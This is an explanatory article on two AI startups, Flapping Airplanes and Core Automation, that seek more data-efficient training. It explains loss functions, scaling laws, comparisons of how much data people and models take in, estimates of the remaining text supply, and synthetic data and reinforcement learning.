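# Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation: two startups trying to make AI learn from less data

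## The two startups and the training method they want to replace

Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation are young AI laboratories that want to build models that learn from far less data than today's models need. A language model like those behind ChatGPT trains on trillions of words, far more than any person reads or hears in a lifetime. The founders of both companies think a different way of training could close much of that gap. They hope to improve data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, which is how little training data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. A system with a tenfold gain matches a baseline trained on ten times as much data.

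In January 2026, The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reported on both companies. Flapping Airplanes had just raised $180 million to build systems that learn more like people, who it estimated are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It expected to need new loss functions (the loss is the error score that training tries to lower) and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure that lowers it. The Decoder, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that Core Automation was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Its founder wanted to build a model that needs 100 times less data and learns continuously from experience. The company's long-term plans included AI agents that would develop "self-replicating factories" and eventually terraform planets.

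*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had raised another $1 billion by October 2026 without a product on sale. Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million in August, according to Axios (2026). None of this coverage gives a measured gain in data efficiency for either company, and most of what outsiders know about their methods is what the companies aim to do.

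### The founders

Brothers Ben and Asher Spector started Flapping Airplanes with Aidan Smith in late 2025. Ben Spector did doctoral work at Stanford under the computer scientist Chris Ré and founded Prod, an incubator that helped start several well-known AI companies, according to *Better Wings*, a post by GV, an investor in the company. Asher Spector had recently finished a doctorate in statistics, also at Stanford. Smith had spent three years at the brain-implant company Neuralink while in college, according to *Taking Flight*, a post by Index Ventures, another investor. The brothers were 25 and 26 when Sequoia Capital's David Cahn described their company as a "young person's AGI lab" in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people in every area.

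Investors have every reason to praise founders they have just funded, so the biographical facts are the useful part of these posts. Those facts include no experience of training the largest models. The founders do not seem to see that as a handicap. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Smith said the company, then eleven people, was staying out of the bidding war for engineers who had trained trillion-parameter models and was hiring partly for curiosity.

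Jerry Tworek, who founded Core Automation, has the experience they lack. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on the research that became o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he left in January 2026 because risky fundamental research no longer had a place at a company that puts measures such as user growth first. He made the same complaint about the other large laboratories, which he thinks all refine one technology and sell products that most users cannot tell apart.

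### How a language model learns now

Before a language model can process text, software splits it into units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The sentence "The ferry leaves at noon." might become six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand entries, and the model receives only these numbers.

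The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out random. Its architecture is how those parameters are arranged and connected. The standard architecture for language models is the transformer, in which the calculation at each position in a text can draw directly on every earlier position. Given the tokens for "The ferry leaves at", a transformer computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Suppose that early in training it gives "noon" a probability of 5%.

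The loss function converts that prediction into one number. This is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so here the loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0. At a probability of 50% it would have been 0.7, and at complete certainty it would have been zero. Because only the probability of the actual next token counts, the model is penalized as much for probability placed on "midday", which means the same thing, as for probability placed on "walrus". A person who learned the ferry times this way would miss much of the information in the sentence, which is one reason to suspect that the loss function wastes data.

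Next, gradient descent changes the parameters. For each parameter, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one number moved a little. Each parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = θ − η × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)

Here θ is the parameter and η is the step size. After one step the probability of "noon" might go from 5% to 5.1%, and the loss from 3.00 to 2.98. Developers keep the steps small because the parameters used in a prediction about ferries are also used in predictions about almost everything else, and a step large enough to fix "noon" at once would spoil many of the others. In practice they also average the slopes over millions of tokens before each step and use refined versions of the rule. A procedure like this, which changes the parameters in response to data, is called a learning algorithm.

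Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, repeats this cycle over trillions of tokens. It uses most of the training text and gives the model most of its knowledge.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make the attempts that scored well more likely. OpenAI made o1 this way, so Tworek has first-hand experience of the method. He said in a podcast interview reported by The Decoder that scaling it up had proved less powerful than he once believed. Asher Spector argued in the interview summarised by TBPN Digest that most reinforcement learning trains a model on one task and then on another in isolation, and so fails to build a system that carries its learning across tasks.

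Finally, the developer freezes the parameters and releases the model. If the ferry company moves the departure to one o'clock and a user mentions it, the correction stays in the text of that conversation and no parameter changes. The next user who asks may well get "noon" as the answer. Search tools and stored notes work around this by adding new text to the model's input while leaving the parameters unchanged. This often works, but the model doesn't learn from that text as it did in pretraining.

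### Where each company would break in

Flapping Airplanes wants to change the middle of this process. A new loss function would change what counts as an error, and a replacement for gradient descent would change how an error alters the parameters. The Decoder reported nothing else about the method except a promise of "weird, new ideas", and Index Ventures says the company does not want to commit to a single technical path from the start. That is a reasonable way to run research, but it leaves outsiders with no definite proposal to test.

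Core Automation objects to more of the process. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reported that, at its launch, the company announced learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that should scale better than the transformer. Tworek became more critical of the transformer during the year. In January he said it could still improve, but he found new architectures more interesting. He went further in a later interview, which the Chinese journalist 许 summarised for a financial news site in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年*. There he called the transformer the bottleneck on faster progress, and said a new laboratory would lose by competing with OpenAI and Anthropic at training transformers. The second claim could be true for financial reasons alone, even if the transformer had decades of improvement left.

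Tworek also wants to replace models that stop learning once they are released. In a podcast quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he said that when a model fails at something, it has no very good mechanism "to update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure." He points out that people have no separate learning mode that ends before they start work. Core Automation's main goal is therefore an architecture that learns while in use and from the people using it, an ability known as continual learning.

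New architectures are only part of the plan, though press coverage tends to describe all of it that way, and The Decoder used the phrase for both companies. In *More learning, less data*, the machine-learning researcher Albert Gu distinguishes the learning algorithm, the objective function (another name for the loss function) and the architecture. He reasons that human learning proves that some choice of these, or some combination, must be more sample-efficient than the current one. It does not show which of them to change.

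The three can vary independently. An engineer can replace the transformer with a design that carries forward a compact running summary of the text instead of directly accessing every earlier token, and still train it on next-token loss by gradient descent. An engineer can also keep the transformer and train it to predict several tokens ahead, which changes the loss but barely changes the architecture. Neither of the changes that Flapping Airplanes has named involves architecture. Core Automation wants a new architecture, but a model that keeps learning after release also needs a rule for safely changing its parameters from small amounts of new experience as it arrives, which a new architecture does not by itself provide.

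### What the scaling law allows

How much could the standard recipe save without any such change? A scaling law gives a rough answer. This is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, and the usual form, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pretraining, averaged over tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not fully predictable. The ferry, for example, might have left at dawn. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to the results. a and b set how quickly each extra loss shrinks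 as N and D grow.

DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the size term is about 0.08 and the data term about 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. If the developer halves the data, the data term rises to 0.20, and the model has to be about five times larger to shrink the size term enough to bring the loss back to 1.94. Training compute, the amount of calculation, grows roughly with N times D, so the larger model needs about two and a half times as much compute, even with half the data.

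A larger model can make up for only a limited cut in data. Even an infinitely large one would remove only the 0.08 that comes from limited size, which by this formula would offset a cut of a little over fourfold. With the constants from a 2024 refit by researchers at Epoch AI, the maximum is closer to sevenfold. Neither number is very reliable as a prediction, because nobody has trained a model anywhere near that limit and the formula describes transformers that read each piece of text about once. But Tworek wants a factor of 100, and Flapping Airplanes hopes to narrow a gap that it estimates is at least a factor of 100,000, so larger models alone will not get either company to its goal.

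They could get there by changing B or b, which are specific to a particular architecture, loss function and learning algorithm. On DeepMind's figures, a hundredfold gain in data efficiency would mean cutting B to a little over a quarter of its present value. Improving the exponent b would help more, because the benefit grows with the amount of data, whereas a lower B multiplies data efficiency by the same factor at every scale. It can easily be unclear from a small experiment which of the two has improved. If Flapping Airplanes trains with a new loss function, its training loss will no longer be comparable with L, so it will have to show its gain on next-token prediction or on tasks that both kinds of model can attempt.

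Any such claim should also include a figure for compute. A method that needs a hundredth of the data but a hundred times the calculation per token would be an advance in fields where data is scarce, such as robotics, but would not make training cheaper. According to TBPN Digest, Smith said in January that he suspected data-efficient models might be larger than current ones and no cheaper to run, because he thought the brain uses more compute per token than current models do.

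By October the company was promising to use less data and fewer chips. According to Stanciuc, Asher Spector told Bloomberg that demand for AI would outrun the supply of both, and that getting even 10% more out of each chip would be worth a great deal. Smith added that the company is building an in-house alternative to the code that operates Nvidia's chips to achieve this. If the software works, it will make training and running models cheaper, but it will not reduce the amount of text needed to train them.

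## How much more data models need than people

Counting words gives a rough check on Flapping Airplanes' estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by the age of 18, and Patel uses a round figure of 200 million tokens. (Strictly, 210 million words would be about 280 million tokens, but that hardly matters in a ratio this large.) For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

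20 trillion ÷ 200 million = 100,000

This is the bottom of the company's range. The top would require a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Patel says the most capable models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so such a model may exist, but developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their token counts. Developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the counts for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, and Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025.

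| Model | Training tokens | Ratio if a person takes in 200 million tokens | Ratio if a person takes in 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 | 4,900 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 | 5,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 | 12,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 | 13,000 |

The last column is there because Flapping Airplanes has used a much higher human figure than Patel's. According to the company's description in a startup directory, startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, people take in "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood". If "a few" means three, every ratio in the table falls well short of the company's range, and a model would have to train on 300 trillion tokens to reach the bottom of it. The company's range could still be right, because "at most" allows for a far lower human figure, but the company has not published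 a calculation that connects its two numbers. It seems to expect disagreement, since its website gives a special email address for people who dispute the estimate, according to IQ.wiki's *Flapping Airplanes*.

A person's word count can reach the billions if it includes words the person produces. *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, a blog post, estimates that a language-heavy office worker hears, reads, says, writes and thinks up to 381,000 tokens a day, or about 4 billion over 30 adult years. But inner speech is strange training data, because it contains nothing the learner did not already have. At the other extreme, the LessWrong essay cites recordings of small children which suggest that they hear a few million adult words a year, or tens of millions by the age of 12. The BabyLM contest, in which researchers train models on child-sized amounts of text, rounds this up to 100 million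 words. The human figures vary more than the model figures, so they account for most of the uncertainty in the ratio.

Popular versions of the comparison also go out of date quickly. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At Patel's rate, a person would take in only about a trillion tokens in that time and would need 1.8 million years to take in twenty trillion.

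### How far a hundredfold cut would go

Core Automation's goal of using 100 times less data would bring 20 trillion tokens down to 200 billion, which is still 1,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Flapping Airplanes' larger numbers are estimates of the gap between people and models, while Core Automation's is the improvement its founder, Jerry Tworek, hopes to make. A lab could believe the gap is a millionfold and still be delighted with a hundredfold gain.

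Flapping Airplanes has no comparable public target. According to TBPN Digest, co-founder Aidan Smith has raised the possibility of a millionfold improvement and talked about what it would do for businesses that want a model adapted to their own field.

### What children take in besides words

Children also see, hear and touch things, and counting only words leaves all of this out. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens of text. The LessWrong essay reworks his calculation. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second, whereas measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits, an eighth as much. Each human eye has about a million fibres, and because both eyes see nearly the same scene, the essay counts the second as adding only 20%.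 A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12:

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 300 terabytes. If each token carries about four bits of information, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens contain about 20 terabytes. By this measure, the child has received 15 times as much data as the model, so people learn less efficiently than the model does.

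Patel gets a different answer by converting sensory input into tokens. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, so a model trained on 20 trillion would have had between 100 and 2,000 times as much data. Neither conversion is very satisfactory, because much of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly identical to what reached it the second before, and nobody knows how many bits of visual input are equivalent to one word.

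Blind people offer a better test of whether the extra data matters. Patel points out that people without sight or hearing have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the LessWrong essay disputes, made the same point in a comment on it. He thinks over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, although he had not double-checked the figure. If he is right, a child born blind receives less than 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, under a sixth of what is in Llama 4 Scout's text. But the essay's guess is that the other senses together bring in about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child still gets far more than the model.

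Even if Byrnes's figure is right, the argument shows only that people can do without vision. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, asks questions and finds out what happens. Patel goes further and claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than his 200 million tokens. That is doubtful for deaf people who grow up among fluent signers, since signing is also language.

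### What evolution could have stored

Perhaps the comparison should also include billions of years of evolution. On this view, a baby is more like a pretrained model than one with random parameters, and the words heard in childhood are only the final stage of training.

The genome is too small for this to be literally true. It has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store, so the total is about 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an article on a Wellesley College website, gives about 700. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter.) At two bytes per parameter, 750 megabytes would hold 375 million parameters, but Patel puts the largest current models at roughly five trillion. The genome must also describe the rest of the body. *AI Learning Efficiency* adds that genes do not vary with the language a child grows up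 speaking, so children must learn its vocabulary rather than inherit it.

A better way of learning would need much less room. The loss function used for language models fits on one line, and Patel suspects that evolution found better loss functions, along with better settings for the learning process. This would be good news for Flapping Airplanes, which expects to need new loss functions. But even a short formula can take a very long search to find. According to the LessWrong essay, inborn drives such as curiosity probably help people learn from less data, but evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to find them, with each animal's life as one trial.

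People also bring expectations from their own lives to a new task. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, described in the LessWrong essay, gives some idea of how much these help. The researchers disguised a simple platform game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks or adding textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When they hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many resorted to memorising moves. Losing most of these clues hardly affected an AI agent playing a smaller, related game, because it had never used them.

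In this game, the expectations that the researchers removed accounted for at least a factor of ten. The players kept others, such as the assumption that objects continue to exist, so the full effect may be much larger, but a factor of ten is still far below 100,000.

### Knowledge that no single person has

A model trained on trillions of tokens ends up with a working knowledge of law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of human and programming languages. No person learns all that from 200 million words, so the simple ratio compares two learners who end up at different levels. A fair comparison would use the least text a model needs to match one ordinary adult, which nobody has measured. If 1% of the 20 trillion tokens were enough, the ratio would drop from 100,000 to 1,000, and Core Automation's hundredfold cut would leave a model needing ten times as much data as a person.

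The correction could also make the gap larger, because adults can do things that models have not learned from any amount of data. Patel's example is robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work.

Patel accepts that breadth makes inefficient training worthwhile commercially. No human life is long enough for that much study, and a developer can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. But he objects that individual skills remain expensive to teach even after a model has its broad education. Each skill, he says, takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. A person who already knows how to program, by contrast, does not need 100 professors to learn another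 language. Some of the advertised jobs involve turning old documents into polished Word files. Models also need more practice. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, whereas in a common form of reinforcement learning the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

Some of that effort probably goes toward reliability. A developer wants the model to handle every kind of document its customers have, which is more than a new employee has to handle in the first week. But general knowledge should make each new skill easier to learn, as it does for people, so the range of tasks a model must handle is a poor explanation for what Patel describes.

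### Learning one new thing

Models do sometimes learn very quickly. As the LessWrong essay points out, a good language model can often use a new notation after a single example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Researchers call this in-context learning. Like the corrected ferry time, the example changes only the model's input, so in-context learning cannot replace the lasting learning that both startups want. It does allow a fairer comparison with an adult, since both the adult and the model have already learned a lot before they start the new task.

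According to TBPN Digest, the founders of Flapping Airplanes think models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks. That gap is well below the company's main estimate, and some direct comparisons give even smaller gaps.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares people with one of OpenAI's GPT models on the number game, a standard psychology task. A player sees one or more numbers that fit a hidden rule and judges which other numbers fit it too. After seeing only 16, a person might suspect even numbers, square numbers, powers of two or numbers close to 16. The researchers compared both sets of answers with those of a Bayesian model, which weighs possible rules by how well they explain the examples. People's answers were about equally close to the Bayesian model's whether they had seen one example or several. GPT's answers were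 much further away after one example and became about as close as people's only after four.

This is a gap of about four to one, in a task where the model's parameters stay fixed. However, a single number does not determine the rule, so there is no correct answer to score against. The study measured whether GPT generalises as people and the Bayesian model do, and a sensible learner could generalise differently.

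*Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) tests a more practical kind of learning. A human participant and AI agents watched the same tutorials and answered the same questions, which the tutorials had not covered directly. Both improved with more videos, but the human often needed only one good demonstration, and the agents were less accurate throughout. The human sample was small and the researchers do not treat it as representative, so it would be unwise to calculate a ratio from it.

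Games make it possible to count experience more exactly. In the benchmark that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces, a player has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar visual game by trying things. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates an AI agent on the benchmark, describes a public set of 25 games with 183 levels. The score for a completed level depends on the number of actions the AI took compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time:

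score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, which makes the difference look larger than it is. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 100, it scores 1%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, which could be misread as a fourfold gap. A game's overall score also falls when the AI fails to finish levels, so a low total may reflect games it never worked out.

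The gap has closed on many older video games. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that the LessWrong essay discusses, starts with random parameters and learns each Atari game from about two hours of play. It beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. In Asterix, a fast game with frequent rewards, it scored about 62,000 against 8,500 for people. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring much, it scored 100 against about 70,000. This pattern fits the idea that people do best where they can use outside knowledge about what is worth trying.

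EfficientZero V2 learns so much from two hours of play by building a model of the game, using it to plan, and repeatedly replaying old experience. Byrnes objects to leaving this planning and replay out of the count. He compares it to saying that AlphaZero, which played 40 million games against itself, needed only 100 because the rest could have taken place "in its head". He agrees that such methods are useful to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data. But people usually take in little else while replaying a memory, so he thinks the replay uses up part of a human lifetime and should count for machines too.

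In driving, the gap between people and models depends on whether a person's earlier life counts as training. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 330,000 times the teenager's practice for Waymo and 17 million times for Tesla. If the teenager's 16 years of waking life also count as training, the ratios fall to about 70 and 3,600. These ratios are rough, since not every mile becomes training data and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The software also has to run on a small computer in the car, which limits how large the model can be.

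Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare the teenager's hours of practice with Waymo's training data, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argues that the brain can do things no existing algorithm can, even with the same data. He knows of no general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, it would have been a much easier route to self-driving cars than the one Waymo and Tesla took. In reply, the essayist gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times Byrnes's 30 hours.

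## Whether a shortage of data is holding AI back

A model that needs 100,000 times as much text as a person is wasteful, but workable if there is enough text. Sequoia backed Flapping Airplanes because it believed text was running short. Cahn wrote in his post about the investment that there is only one internet, "and we've run out of it", so data rather than compute now limits further scaling of AI. This is right only if developers have used up nearly all the text worth training on, they have nothing to replace it with, and AI progress is slowing as a result.

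### How much text is left

Training a model does not consume the text. "Running out" means that a developer who already uses everything suitable cannot make the next dataset any larger. The research group Epoch AI has tried several times to work out when that will happen. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they revised heavily in 2024, start from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

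250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

These numbers are all uncertain, so the researchers give a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens, with a median of 510 trillion. Much of this text is junk, and they think that after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without making the model noticeably worse. They then multiply the usable amount by up to five, because a model keeps learning for a while when it is trained on the same text again. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition triples its value, 510 trillion tokens become about 300 trillion, their central estimate of the effective stock.

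Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024. The revised forecast is that developers will use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for the change in a summary of the revision. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which made the estimated stock of good text five times larger. Models can also be trained on the same text more than once, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

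The text could also run out before 2028. Developers often train a small model on more text than would be ideal for their training budget, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about ten times the ideal amount. If every developer used five times the ideal amount, the text would last until 2027.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and finds that the datasets of leading models have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, the 40 trillion tokens used for Llama 4 Scout in 2025 would become about 110 trillion in 2026 and 290 trillion in 2027. So Cahn was probably a year or two early, unless the closed laboratories are well ahead of the open ones, which they may be. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate for the most capable models goes up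 to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and a model at the top of that range would already have used the whole stock.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that after the text ran out, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep making models larger and gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more training compute before the benefit levelled off. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so this would last about three years. After that, Villalobos and colleagues think progress will need something new, such as synthetic data, learning from images and video, or better data efficiency. They expect these efforts to succeed because laboratories will spend more on them as data becomes scarce. Flapping Airplanes is working on a problem that Epoch's researchers also consider important, but its approach is one of several possible solutions.

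### Stretching the text that exists

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written, often by rewriting existing documents in another form. A rewrite contains no new facts about the world, but it can still help a model learn. One likely reason is that the loss function penalizes a model for predicting a synonym of the word in the text, such as "midday" when the text is "The ferry leaves at noon". A rewritten copy can use "midday", or turn the sentence into a question and answer, which gives the model practice with the same fact in different words.

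Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model they trained, another model of the same size, trained on the same tokens, rewrote the documents as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or question-and-answer lists. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best result from the originals alone. When trained only on the originals, the largest model got worse after three passes through them. The new models also consistently outperformed the models that had produced the rewrites. This matters for the leading laboratories, which have no stronger model to copy from.

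In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tested how much more models can learn from limited text when it is rewritten. They gave models of up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that the scaling law recommends. Whenever a model stopped improving, they used reinforcement learning to make the rewriter favour material the model had not yet learned. Matching the test results achieved with rewriting would have taken 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as matching those from rereading alone.

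Yu and Xiong's rewriter, however, started as a language model that other researchers had already trained on far more text. Some of its knowledge may have leaked into the rewrites, although Yu and Xiong rewarded it for staying faithful to the originals. Roberts and colleagues avoid this problem by training the rewriter on the same small dataset, but they score their models on how well the models predict text, which is less informative than how well they perform tasks.

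The type of synthetic text also matters. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models at Meta. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave a clearly higher loss. Mixtures containing these textbooks also showed signs of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models learn from other models' output. Synthetic data looked less useful when the researchers extrapolated to larger models.

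Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues tested models of up to 22 billion in a separate experiment with plentiful original text, but Patel puts the largest current models at about five trillion. If a fivefold gain held at that size, it would delay running out of text by only a little over a year and a half, because datasets grow 2.7-fold a year. This would be extra time, since Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of rereading. Rewriting is useful for stretching the supply, but on current evidence it falls far short of the hundredfold saving that Core Automation wants.

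### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text because the model trains on its own scored attempts at problems. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers and generated trillions of tokens of attempts. The ratio is on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for each human-made one.

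This works only if some attempts are good and there is a way to tell which ones. Automatic tests make good software attempts easy to identify. Another model can judge an essay or a business plan, but with less certainty. If a skill is so far outside what a model has learned that every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, which limits how far a model can teach itself. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, adds that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to carry over only weakly to other tasks. If that continues, developers will have to build practice problems for each new kind of work.

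All this practice takes a lot of compute. The model has to generate every attempt, and the developer may also have to run a simulated computer for it to work on and a second model to judge the result. Reinforcement learning therefore eases a shortage of data but makes the shortage of chips worse, which counts against Cahn's claim that compute is no longer the bottleneck. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, attributes an earlier pause in the growth of pretraining to a lack of chips and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. When Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have required at least 200,000 of them.

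### The mathematical results of 2026

The mathematical results AI models produced in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a general stall in AI. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported on an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had already worked through the proof. The full hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from its expected value. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

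According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the result as almost unreadable. That is a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the proof, but it has no bearing on whether models are improving.

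AI use also grew quickly in more ordinary mathematics. In August, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 6% of them, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Claude learned from both text and reinforcement learning, so the proof alone is not enough to determine how much of these advances came from more text and how much from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning should help most in mathematics, because a program such as Lean can check any number of formal proofs without a human expert, and developers can generate new problems much faster than mathematicians write papers. Most likely, pretraining gave the models their knowledge of the field and reinforcement learning produced much of the recent improvement.

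Forethought argues similarly about AI as a whole, saying that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good web text, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. Cahn seems to be right that the supply of text is starting to limit pretraining, but so far he has been wrong to treat that as a limit on AI in general. The proofs are much weaker evidence about work that no program can check, which includes a large part of most jobs.

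### Where there was never much data

Forethought distinguishes a shortage of quantity, where a developer needs more of the same kind of data, from a shortage of coverage, where the data does not show the skill at all. Poor quality is a separate problem, which better examples can fix. Cahn's argument about the internet mainly concerns quantity. Robotics, biology and the internal work of companies mostly lack coverage, and another hundred trillion tokens of web text would do little to fill those gaps.

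People produce text whenever they write to each other, but their physical movements usually go unrecorded, including details such as how hard they grip a cup. To collect data a robot can learn from, a person usually has to operate the robot or wear sensors. Each hour of data takes an hour to record, so a million hours would take about 500 full-time operators a year. Patel's point that millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced robots capable of complex, open-ended work is therefore a better argument for data efficiency than any count of web pages. Robots can also practise by trial and error, but physical attempts are slow and sometimes break things, and a simulation is useful only as far as it behaves like the real world.

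In biology, each new piece of data can require an experiment. Epoch AI points out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on existing databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Epoch AI expects that developers will need similar databases for a wider range of molecules. A language model can reword descriptions of known proteins, but this doesn't reveal the shape of an unknown one. Reinforcement learning can help if a laboratory test can score the model's proposals, but each round then has to wait for the test.

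Office work leaves plenty of documents but few records of how people made them. Forethought gives the example of financial modeling in Excel, where an AI developer may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no demonstration of someone building one step by step. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury. Data companies such as Scale AI have shifted from hiring crowds of ordinary workers to hiring specialists. The startup Mechanize turns real software systems into practice environments for reinforcement learning.

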